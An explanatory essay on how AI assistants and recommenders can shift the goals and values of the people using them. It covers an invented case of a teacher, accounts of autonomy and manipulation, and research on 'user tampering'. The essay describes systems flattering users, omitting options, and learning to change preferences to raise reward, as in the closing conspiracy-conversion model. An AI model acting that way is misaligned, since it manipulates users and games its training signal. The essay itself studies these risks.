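# How AI systems shape the goals of the people who direct them

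## The person supplies the goals, the system supplies the means

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on request. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of it. People use assistants to write letters, fix software, plan holidays and think through decisions. They usually assume that the person knows what they want and the assistant helps them get it. Researchers have begun to ask whether the assistant can also change what the person wants.

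A *human-AI composite* is a person and an AI system working together, described as one unit that pursues goals. The term does not imply that the two have merged into a single mind. It is useful for asking whose aims their joint work, such as a business plan, serves.

### Who does what

An assistant usually does nothing until someone types a request. It then answers, drafts or acts, and the person judges whether the result is any good and tries again or gives up.

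In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The analysis counts only decisions made during sessions, so it doesn't cover where people got the idea for the software.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe the same arrangement more generally. They write that, for now, the humans who operate AI systems mostly set the goals, and the systems choose only sub-goals and plans. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and the car works out the route. This is practical, because a passenger who had to specify every turn in advance would do better to drive. But Chai and Railton also point out that the concept of an agent doesn't require its goals to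 come from outside. Humans and other animals revise their goals as well as their plans.

The division between the person's goals and the system's means becomes less clear as tasks get bigger. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes *tools*, which perform narrow tasks while a human stays largely in control, from *agents*, which accomplish complex goals on a person's behalf. Its example is an agent that arranges a holiday by researching destinations, judging which best suits the person's preferences and budget, and booking everything. Unlike a taxi passenger, who names the destination, the holidaymaker lets the system choose it, and so leaves the system part of the decision about what to want.

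How much people leave open depends on how they write their requests. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants wrote specifications for long projects, some for a human colleague and some for an AI. They gave the colleague high-level goals (the "compass") and the AI rigid, very detailed directions (the "railway tracks"), including when to check in. Such directions leave a system few gaps to fill. Yet the same participants wanted their ideal AI to have a human's critical thinking and agency as well as its own strengths, and a system like that would presumably need less detailed directions.

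Even in ordinary conversation, the person does not have full control. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a chatbot companion to which the researchers had given a goal for each conversation. Participants did not know about these goals at first. They had the final say over when a chat began and ended, but control shifted from turn to turn within it, and some felt "pushed". The study was small, and it recorded how much control people felt they had, not whether their goals changed.

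### Why the division matters for safety

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with goals of their own. A capable system pursuing almost any goal its makers did not intend would have reason to work around anyone who tried to correct it. Dividing the work between a person and a machine seems to avoid this problem, because answering questions and solving problems takes skill but need not take any lasting goal. The machine would supply the skill, and the person would keep what *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the "dangerous bits": agency, planning and goal-formation. The combination would have a machine's abilities and a human's goals, so it would be about as dangerous as the human in it. A malicious person could still make it quite dangerous, but the danger would be of a familiar kind.

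Developers appeal to the same division, though not all in the same way. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users, in a fixed order of authority. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. Anthropic does want its model to have values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) favours good judgement over strict rules and distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following", but it also says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives.

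All of this assumes that the person's goals form independently of the system. People pick up aims from parents, colleagues and books, and we generally still consider those aims their own. The safety argument requires only that the AI system not be an important source of the person's goals.

What a person and an AI system do together depends on both the person's goals and the system's output. The safety argument treats the goals as coming from outside the system. That is nearly true in a single exchange, but it may not be over three months, because the person making the next request has read all the previous answers. If those answers affect the person's later goals, the system can partly determine the direction of the work even when only the person gives instructions. Some go further and argue that the joint goals drift toward the model's tendencies.

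Two recent philosophical papers reject a clean separation between the person's goals and the system's means. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, start from the standard division, in which humans set goals and make value judgements while AI recognises patterns and rapidly integrates information. They argue that treating AI as external becomes harder to defend as it shapes attention and frames choices, and that users may take AI-generated preferences into their picture of themselves. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, rejects the views of AI as a mere instrument and as an artificial agent, arguing that language models reflect human purposes but also introduce new ones when they filter, rank and generate content.

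These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. Gutoreva and colleagues propose measuring how tightly a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions over repeated interaction, which is roughly how well one can predict either party's choices from the other's. But this index would not settle the matter, because it would be just as high if the system had only adapted to the person as if it had reshaped them.

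### How developers make an assistant

An assistant could influence a person's goals without having any of its own. Its output would only need to be biased in some direction, and such a bias could arise at every stage of the assistant's development.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, on a vast quantity of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. A network that does this well has learned a great deal about how people write, including what they recommend and what they take for granted. At this stage it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it as an assistant would.

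Developers then train the network on human ratings. They collect pairs of responses to the same request and ask people which one is better. From these comparisons they train a second network, the *preference model*, which gives each response a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B comes out as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a preference model gives two responses equal scores, people should prefer each about half the time. If one leads by two points, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Developers use this model in place of human raters, who could never read millions of drafts, and train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained network. Raters ordinarily judge a response when they read it, before they can see how its advice turned out. This is one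 reason theorists ask whether such training can reward a system for changing what people want.

Many developers now add written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one use of that document. Anthropic wanted Claude to flatter people less when they asked about their relationships, so it built synthetic scenarios and had the model write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude, instead of a human rater, then graded the responses against the constitution.

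OpenAI trains and tests its models against its own document, and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. In a separate post, OpenAI says its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should work to understand what the user wants. This rule is sensible, but it is much easier to apply to an agenda that somebody wrote down than to a leaning that nobody chose and that a model picked up from its training text or ratings.

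### Instructions, objectives and values

The word "goal" is too broad to be useful without distinctions, which an invented example helps to draw. A woman who has taught mathematics at a secondary school for eleven years consults an AI assistant for three months about leaving her job to start a tutoring business.

An *instruction* is what a person asks for now, such as a price list. An *objective* is what she is trying to achieve over weeks or months, such as replacing her salary with tutoring income by next summer. A *value* is what she holds important across situations, such as being at home in the evenings, or children getting good teaching whether or not their parents can pay. She would still hold these values if her tutoring business failed. Askell and colleagues draw a similar line between a user's immediate desires and their final goals. For example, somebody who asks Claude to fix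 one bug probably also wants the whole program to work.

None of these is a *belief*, which is what she takes to be true (tutors in her town earn a decent living), an *attitude*, which is how favourably she regards something (self-employment appeals to her), or an *action*, such as handing in her notice. The differences show up in an example from Anthropic's work on how assistants might undermine users' judgement, in which a person asks about trouble with a partner. If the assistant confirms the person's reading of events without question, a belief may become less accurate. If it tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace a value. If it drafts an angry message that they send unchanged, they have taken an action they might not have taken alone.

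A change in belief can change a person's objective without changing any of their values. Suppose the teacher cares about time at home and financial security, and gives them weights that add up to one. On a scale from 0 to 1, staying at the school scores 0.2 for time at home and 1 for security. Tutoring scores 0.8 for time at home, and its security score is the probability that the business covers her bills. Each option's overall score is the weighted sum of its two scores.

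| | Weight on time | Weight on security | Chance the business covers her bills | Score for staying | Score for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Belief moves a little | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Belief moves further | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Values move, belief does not | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

At the start she should stay in her job. If the assistant persuades her that the business has a 70% chance of success rather than 40%, she should leave, even though she cares about the same things as before. If the 70% is accurate, the assistant has simply given her good advice. She should also leave if her estimate stays at 40% but she comes to care more about her evenings and less about money. Somebody who saw only the resignation could not tell whether her estimate or her priorities had changed.

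In the second row, her belief has changed but her objective has not. This matters for reading the research because most experiments with conversational AI measure beliefs, attitudes or one-off choices. Their results don't show whether anyone's objectives changed, let alone their values.

### The teacher's three months

Real people bring assistants questions like hers. Anthropic found that about 38,000 of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. The company does not want Claude to tell a person that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic could not tell from transcripts alone whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

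In the invented case, much of what the assistant does concerns only means. It explains how to register as self-employed, lays out a weekly timetable, and writes the price list. At other points it could change what she wants.

In the first week she writes that she is exhausted and thinking of tutoring full time, and asks how she would go about it. The system could assume she has decided to leave and list the steps, or it could treat the exhaustion as the problem and bring up part-time work or a different school. Both replies are reasonable, but they lead her toward different goals.

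In the third week she asks the assistant what tutors earn. Her estimate of whether the business can cover her bills depends partly on which figures it gives her and which it leaves out, and the table shows how the choice of figures alone might decide the matter. Two weeks later she pastes in her plan and the assistant calls it excellent. The praise doesn't give her a new goal, but it may make her more committed to the one she has.

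The business plan she asks for in the seventh week is a subtler case, because the system supplies part of the goal as well as the means. She doesn't say how big a business she has in mind, and the draft has her hiring four tutors in the second year. She had pictured herself teaching one pupil at a time at her kitchen table, but she keeps the line because it looks professional, and by the end of the month she is reading about payroll.

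Then she admits to feeling guilty about the pupils she would leave behind. The assistant replies that she is allowed to put herself first. Perhaps she is, but that reply addresses how much her duty to those children should count, which is a question about her values. In the eleventh week, tired of the whole thing, she stops weighing the decision herself and asks the assistant to tell her whether to go, and it does.

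In the last week she asks the assistant for a resignation letter. It is again supplying only the means and has no effect on what she wants, although this is the reply that leads to her leaving her job.

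## What counts as an AI system changing someone's goals

After three months the teacher wants something she did not want at the start, but it doesn't follow that the assistant changed her goals. She has also had a hard winter term, and perhaps a friend left the same school and looks happier for it. She might have written the same letter without using the assistant.

Experiments can help answer the causal question of whether an assistant changed a person's goals. The normative question of whether anything is wrong with that change depends on what makes a goal a person's own, and philosophers have several conflicting accounts of that.

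### Changed compared with what

A *goal shift* is a change in a person's objectives or values that would not have happened without the AI system. This definition compares what happened with a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the system. Formal definitions of influence in machine learning use the same comparison. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system, so researchers compare groups. They assign people at random so that the groups are alike on average, treat the groups differently, and attribute the difference in results to the treatment.

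The result then depends on what the comparison group gets. Suppose 4,000 teachers who have thought about leaving the profession take part in an experiment, with 1,000 in each of four groups. One group gets nothing, one reads a leaflet about self-employment, one talks to an AI assistant, and one talks to a careers adviser. A month later, 20% of the teachers who got nothing say they plan to leave within the year, against 30% of those who read the leaflet, 30% of those who talked to the assistant and 36% of those who talked to the adviser. The assistant raised the share of teachers who plan to leave by ten points compared with nothing, had no effect compared with the leaflet, and lowered the share by six points compared with the adviser.

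All of these statements are true. Comparing the assistant with nothing shows whether it has any effect. Comparing it with the leaflet shows whether conversation adds anything to the information, and comparing it with the adviser shows whether it sways people more than a kind of influence we already accept. Adding a group that uses a different AI system would show whether the effect comes from one model's leanings. Readers learn very little from a claim that AI does or doesn't change people's plans unless they know which comparison group the researchers used.

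Even "no AI" is hard to define outside an experiment. Without an assistant, the teacher might have asked her sister during those three months, or read a forum full of former teachers, and the forum could have pushed her harder than any chatbot. It therefore matters that Anthropic could not tell from its transcripts whom people would have asked instead.

Averages can also hide an effect. If the assistant makes teachers more determined to do what they were already leaning towards, whether leaving or staying, the share who plan to leave might not change, even though the assistant has affected nearly all of them. Researchers can detect *entrenchment*, a person becoming more fixed or more extreme in the goal they started with, only if they also measure how firmly people hold their plans.

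Measuring people's starting goals is difficult because asking about a preference already influences it, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* after reviewing decades of research on decisions. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the probabilities are the same, and they express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. A researcher who asks the teacher in September whether she would like to leave may start her thinking about leaving. Asking every group the same question partly solves this, because the question then nudges everyone, but it can't show what people would have wanted had nobody asked. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which is probably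 true of many people who bring a career decision to a chatbot.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any starting point free of influence. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes the self as a process shaped by relationships with parents, friends, colleagues and tools. On this view, preferences arise from these interactions and don't exist before them. This seems right, but we can still ask whether an assistant changed someone's goals. The baseline can be the same woman with her sister and the forum in place of the assistant, rather than a person free of influence. The relational view does challenge the idea that a goal is a person's own only if nobody else put it there.

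### Which changes are objectionable

Many goal shifts are welcome. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and health services set out to change what people want, and few of us think a child's sense of fairness is fake because a school helped form it. The tests below are attempts to distinguish these cases from the ones that worry people.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires that are a person's own from those that are not by the person's attitude to them. People have desires about their desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), which summarises Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead to action, and has no objection at some still higher level to wanting this. Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates the craving with one who is glad of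 it. Only the glad addict acts on a desire that is, in this sense, the addict's own. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

John Christman thought this left out how the desire arose. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, credits him with adding a person's history to an account that had considered only the present structure of their wants. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The others are that nothing inhibiting self-reflection explains the lack of resistance, and that the reflection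 was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele noticed that these conditions cover only how the person reflected on the way the desire formed, not whether they are thinking clearly now. Christman replied in a letter that present rationality should count too. This could matter a lot for the teacher, who may have been clear-headed in September and worn out by December.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster was concerned with preferences that adapt to circumstances, as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He objected that the fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, without noticing why, rather than because it has weighed their merits. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that such preferences may be faulty because people form them for the wrong kind of reason. The fact that something is unavailable is a good reason to stop pursuing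 it, but no reason to think it bad. Enoch also distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Sovereignty is roughly having the final say over one's life, and non-alienation is roughly living by one's own deeper commitments. Developers who point out that the user always makes the final decision are defending sovereignty, but an assistant could leave that fully intact and still draw someone away from what they care about.

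Other writers focus on the influence instead of the desire. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. In related work, they explain that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. On this view, an open argument is never manipulation, however bad it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that a lot of ordinary manipulation happens openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and someone who guilt-trips another person usually doesn't either.

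Rival accounts therefore treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, or as trickery that leads people into false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Joseph Raz comes closest to the subject here when he writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Many of these accounts require the manipulator to intend the effect, so they are hard to apply to a language model, which may have no intention in the relevant sense. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by describing manipulators as negligent, meaning that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for doing what the manipulators want. A company that trains a model to win approval, and never checks whether it does so by giving good reasons, might fit that description even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

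The EU's AI Act (2024) sets a narrower test. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

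*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a different kind of case, in which nobody hides anything and the person may even ask for the change. Nguyen tells of a couple on a long European holiday with old friends who skipped the opera because it would not give them enough steps on their Fitbits. In *value capture*, a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. The person adopts that version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their reasoning. Using a number as a rough guide doesn't count. Someone who asks after a few months whether counting steps has made them feel any better, and drops the target if not, is still guided by the richer value.

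School grades are one of Nguyen's examples of simplification. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future lawyer, but a grade puts both on one scale, which suits administrators and employers. Nguyen adds that capture need not change what people say they value. An academic may still profess a love of truth while judging every article by its citations, which Nguyen calls *application capture*. Nguyen thinks capture is harmful because ready-made values can't be fitted to the particular person who adopts them. In an earlier draft of the paper, Nguyen blamed a loss of autonomy, but dropped that argument after reading feminist critics of idealised pictures of autonomy and remains undecided about it.

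An AI assistant is a less natural source of value capture than a step counter, because a person can talk back to it and ask it to rephrase. But it could still offer a neat sentence ("what you really value is independence") to a woman who has not worked out what she cares about, and she could adopt it unchanged.

Finally, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition developed for AI assistants. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the land is scrub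 when it holds endangered species. It might leave the facts alone but press them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think, which they are busy and submit anyway.

Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that hold across situations, much as in the teacher's case. They don't count every change in behaviour or loss of skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they own a GPS receiver isn't disempowered in this sense. Deferring to an authority doesn't automatically count either. The definition is very useful because researchers can apply it. Sharma and colleagues applied it to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, though they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. The definition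 is also so broad that an honest mistake about train times counts as disempowering someone a little, because it makes their beliefs less accurate.

### Five versions of the teacher's case

The differences between these tests are easier to see if the assistant treats the teacher in five different ways.

Suppose the assistant correctly tells her that the only tutoring agency in town has sixty families on its waiting list. She becomes much more confident that the business will cover her bills and decides to leave. This is a goal shift because her objective changed as a result of the assistant, but she has no reason to complain.

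In another version she has already decided to go, and the assistant openly argues against going. It points out that the children she worries about most have parents who can't pay for a tutor. She argues back for a week and then gives up the plan.

Or suppose the AI system tells her only true and encouraging things about tutoring, but never mentions that her school offers part-time contracts. She assumes part-time work is impossible, and after some weeks she says she never much wanted it.

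The assistant also calls each draft of her business plan excellent, as it would have called almost anybody's. She already wanted to leave, but now she is sure of it and has stopped looking at other schools. This is entrenchment, because the praise strengthened a goal she already had.

In the last version she has started tutoring and asks the assistant to monitor the business. Every Sunday it reports her income per hour. She left partly because she believed children should get good teaching whether or not their parents can pay. By spring she has dropped two pupils on reduced fees because they lowered her hourly income, and she feels she is doing well.

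The table shows whether each test gives grounds for an objection.

| | Endorsement on reflection | Acceptance of the process | Adaptation to circumstances | Hidden influence | Value capture | Situational disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns a fact | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| The assistant argues her out of her plan | No | No | No | No | No | Arguably |
| She sees only one side | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if intent is not needed | No | Yes |
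| The assistant praises her into it | No | Probably | No | Arguably | No | If her beliefs change |
| She comes to want what it measures | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests give different results for open argument because Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even with good intentions. That worry applies if the teacher simply adopted the assistant's view of how much poorer pupils should count. But she heard the reasons and had a week to answer them, and a colleague could have made the same argument. If this influence were objectionable, most moral conversation would seem to be objectionable too.

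Each statement in the one-sided information is true, but the fault lies in the selection, which she can't see. Christman asks whether she would have resisted had she known, and she will probably be furious if she finds out about the part-time contracts after she has resigned. It is harder to call this manipulation, because the assistant may only have followed the direction of her questions.

Praise is harder to classify. She can see the compliment, but she can't tell from her own conversation that the assistant compliments nearly everyone. If she knew that, she would discount the praise. If the flattery raises her estimate of success without any new evidence, her beliefs have become less accurate. If it only cheers her up, the definition of situational disempowerment barely applies, even though she has closed off her other options.

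Most of the tests do not flag the Sunday figure, because she asked for it, understands how it works, and is happy. Only Nguyen's account and that of Sharma and colleagues do. On Nguyen's, the problem is that a crude number has replaced a richer idea of good teaching. On Sharma and colleagues', it is that dropping the two pupils conflicts with something she still thinks is important. If she stopped thinking it was important, her actions would fit her values again, and she would no longer count as disempowered on their account.

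### When a change produces its own approval

The endorsement column of the table contains no objections, because Frankfurt's test depends on the teacher's current attitudes, and in every version she ends up content with what she wants. If an assistant changes both a person's goal and the attitudes with which she judges it, she will approve of the goal however hard she reflects, and a more thorough change will make her approval more sincere. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. In the teacher's case it might not even be a coincidence, since a single influence could have produced both the desire and her approval of it.

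Christman's appeal to history is the natural reply. The teacher's contentment doesn't count if she reached it by a route she would have rejected, or under something that stopped her from reflecting. This handles the flattery well enough, but the test depends on which version of her we imagine judging the route. The teacher as she is now may well accept it because of her new attitudes. If we use the teacher as she was in September, any change she would have rejected then doesn't count, and people's earlier selves would have rejected a great many good changes. Nguyen, for example, describes a friend who talked him into loving jazz, which plenty of people would have resisted at sixteen.

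A second defence is to be strict about what counts as endorsement. According to the notes on autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind set stringent conditions for authentic endorsement, so not every feeling of approval qualifies. One could require that the teacher be rested, know how the assistant works, and think it over without the assistant. These sensible requirements would catch a decision she made out of exhaustion. They do less about a slow change in what she cares about, because that change will remain after she has rested.

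Nguyen's approach doesn't depend on her approval. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people try out goals and learn from how it feels to live by them. When he took up rock climbing, he pursued harder and harder grades, which made him miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and came home restored. Boredom and dread are evidence about a goal even when the person officially endorses it. If the teacher dreads Sundays, she learns something that she can't learn from the income figure. But as Nguyen concedes, captured people are often wholehearted and energetic, so there may be no dread to notice.

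Kanwal and Tran require changes in people's preferences to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, bounded against manipulation and empowering under uncertainty, as well as endorsed on reflection. This list is less elegant than a single test, but a system that manufactured people's endorsement would still have to meet the other four requirements.

Another test is to tell the teacher what the assistant left out and how freely it praises, then see whether she still wants to leave. This is probably the best practical check, provided it comes early. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people value an option more after choosing it, and stick with failing ventures because of what they have already put in. So a teacher who learns about the omissions and the easy praise only after handing in her notice has strong reasons to say she would do it again.

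An experiment could test whether her approval is evidence that the plan is her own. Suppose researchers randomly assign teachers to two assistants, one leaning gently towards leaving teaching and the other towards staying, and a year later the two groups have different plans but are equally happy with them. Then a teacher's happiness with her plan is no evidence that it came from her rather than from the assistant. Many of the teachers might have been open to either choice, and each might be living by values she really holds and have no complaint. But the assistants' leanings would still have changed how many of them stayed in teaching.

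## Why a system rewarded for satisfying people can gain by changing what they want

In the imagined experiment with two assistants, the researchers would deliberately give each assistant its leaning. A system can also pick up a leaning that nobody chose, if changing people raises its training score. Researchers first worked this out for *recommender systems*, the programs that choose which song, video or post a person sees next.

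Suppose a music service trains its recommender to get as many plays as it can from thirty recommendations. A listener with broad tastes plays about four songs in ten, so the recommender can expect 12 plays from her. A listener who wants only one kind of dance music plays seven in ten, because the service has plenty of it and can easily predict which tracks will appeal. Now suppose the recommender could give the first listener this narrower taste by recommending ten dance tracks in a row, of which she would play only one. The other twenty recommendations would then bring 14 plays, making 15 in total. The recommender would get three more plays by changing her taste than by catering to the taste she already had.

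A training objective creates an *influence incentive* when the behaviour that scores best under it changes what the person wants. A music recommender that only picks the song a listener is most likely to play next would not learn this behaviour, because it would never recommend songs she skips now in order to change her taste and gain more plays later. A recommender trained by *reinforcement learning* could, because it tries out actions and adjusts itself to raise its total score over a whole sequence of steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) reports that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations.

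### User tampering

In a paper first posted in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender manipulating people's opinions or interests to get more engagement from them later. They call tampering "learnable" if the recommender's choices can affect a user's interests and the change would raise the recommender's score. A recommender "exploits" tampering only if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect anyone's interests. So a recommender that narrows somebody's taste as a by-product of predicting the next click affects them but doesn't exploit tampering.

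Designers can't easily stop a recommender from gaining by changing what people want. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The recommender would have identical records of them, but they would respond differently to an article about national politics. It can tell them apart only by learning from their responses over time, and a system that learns this way can also learn from responses that its own recommendations have changed.

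Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender offered each user thirty political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user was represented by three probabilities, one for clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, with the probability capped at 75%. They based this loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

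The recommender learned the rule by trial and error. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist user got mostly centrist articles, because under the rule the recommender had nothing to gain from this strategy with that user. The same pattern appeared with simulated users that were not part of its training.

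This shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a tampering strategy where one exists. It doesn't show that real readers respond to opposing articles this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans supplied that response themselves. A simple recommender that chose at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, scored about as well as the tampering strategy. But when they retrained their system, it kept arriving at tampering.

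Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether designers could predict the preference shifts a recommender would cause before releasing it, and train it to avoid them, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near either of two other angles, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected to be offered.

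The researchers then scored each recommender's choices against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
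| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learner pushed users toward a narrow range of tastes, where they were very satisfied. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The recommender that looked one step ahead pushed users in the same direction, but not as far. The penalty kept users much closer to their original tastes and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company might disagree.

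The researchers had trained the penalised system on the last two measures, so its good results on them are unsurprising. More usefully, the penalty still worked when they trained the system on a model of users learned from records of past interactions that a real company could collect, instead of directly on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

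### A model of changing wants

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another, and a *reward function* that scores each step. The reward function never changes, which suits a board game but is a poor model of a person whose wants change.

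Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single reward function with a family of them. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world, such as which videos a person has already seen.
- *Θ*, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. A cognitive state *θ* includes anything in the person that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
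- *A*, the actions open to the AI system.
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world will next be in state *s′* and the person in state *θ′*, if they are now in *s* and *θ* and the system does *a*.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that the person in cognitive state *θ* would give to a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′*.

The person is now part of *T*, so the system's actions can change them. A step can also have several scores, because a person in one cognitive state can judge what happened while they were in another. For example, someone sober can judge what they did while drunk. The designer has to decide which of these scores to add up.

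Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a *do-nothing policy*, under which the system always takes an inactive option. A system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state might take, from the first step to the last, compared with that policy. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This definition is broader than user tampering, because it includes accidental side effects.

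The do-nothing policy is a "no AI" baseline, and as usual with such baselines, it is hard to say what would happen without the AI. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. It has to show something, so they treat ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Influence in this sense can also occur without a goal shift. When the teacher became more optimistic about the business, her new belief changed her cognitive state and the scores she would have given to advice about resigning, but not her goals. Carroll and colleagues think a pure change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But they point out that current methods of learning what people want can't cleanly separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, so a system trained with those methods would treat them all alike.

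### Bob's conversion

The main example is a man called Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. In his original state, Bob hates the idea of seeing such content, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see it, even if he stopped believing.

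| Who is judging | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that at each step the system gets the score Bob gives at that moment, much as a recommender gets a click or no click. If it does nothing for three steps, it collects 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows him conspiracy content each time, the original Bob scores the first step at −100, but the converted Bob scores the other two at +100 each. The total is 100, so the system does better by converting him.

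Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and conversion earns 100*H* − 200. With two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and conversion earns 0, so the system should leave him alone. With three or more steps, conversion earns more, and over ten steps it earns 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

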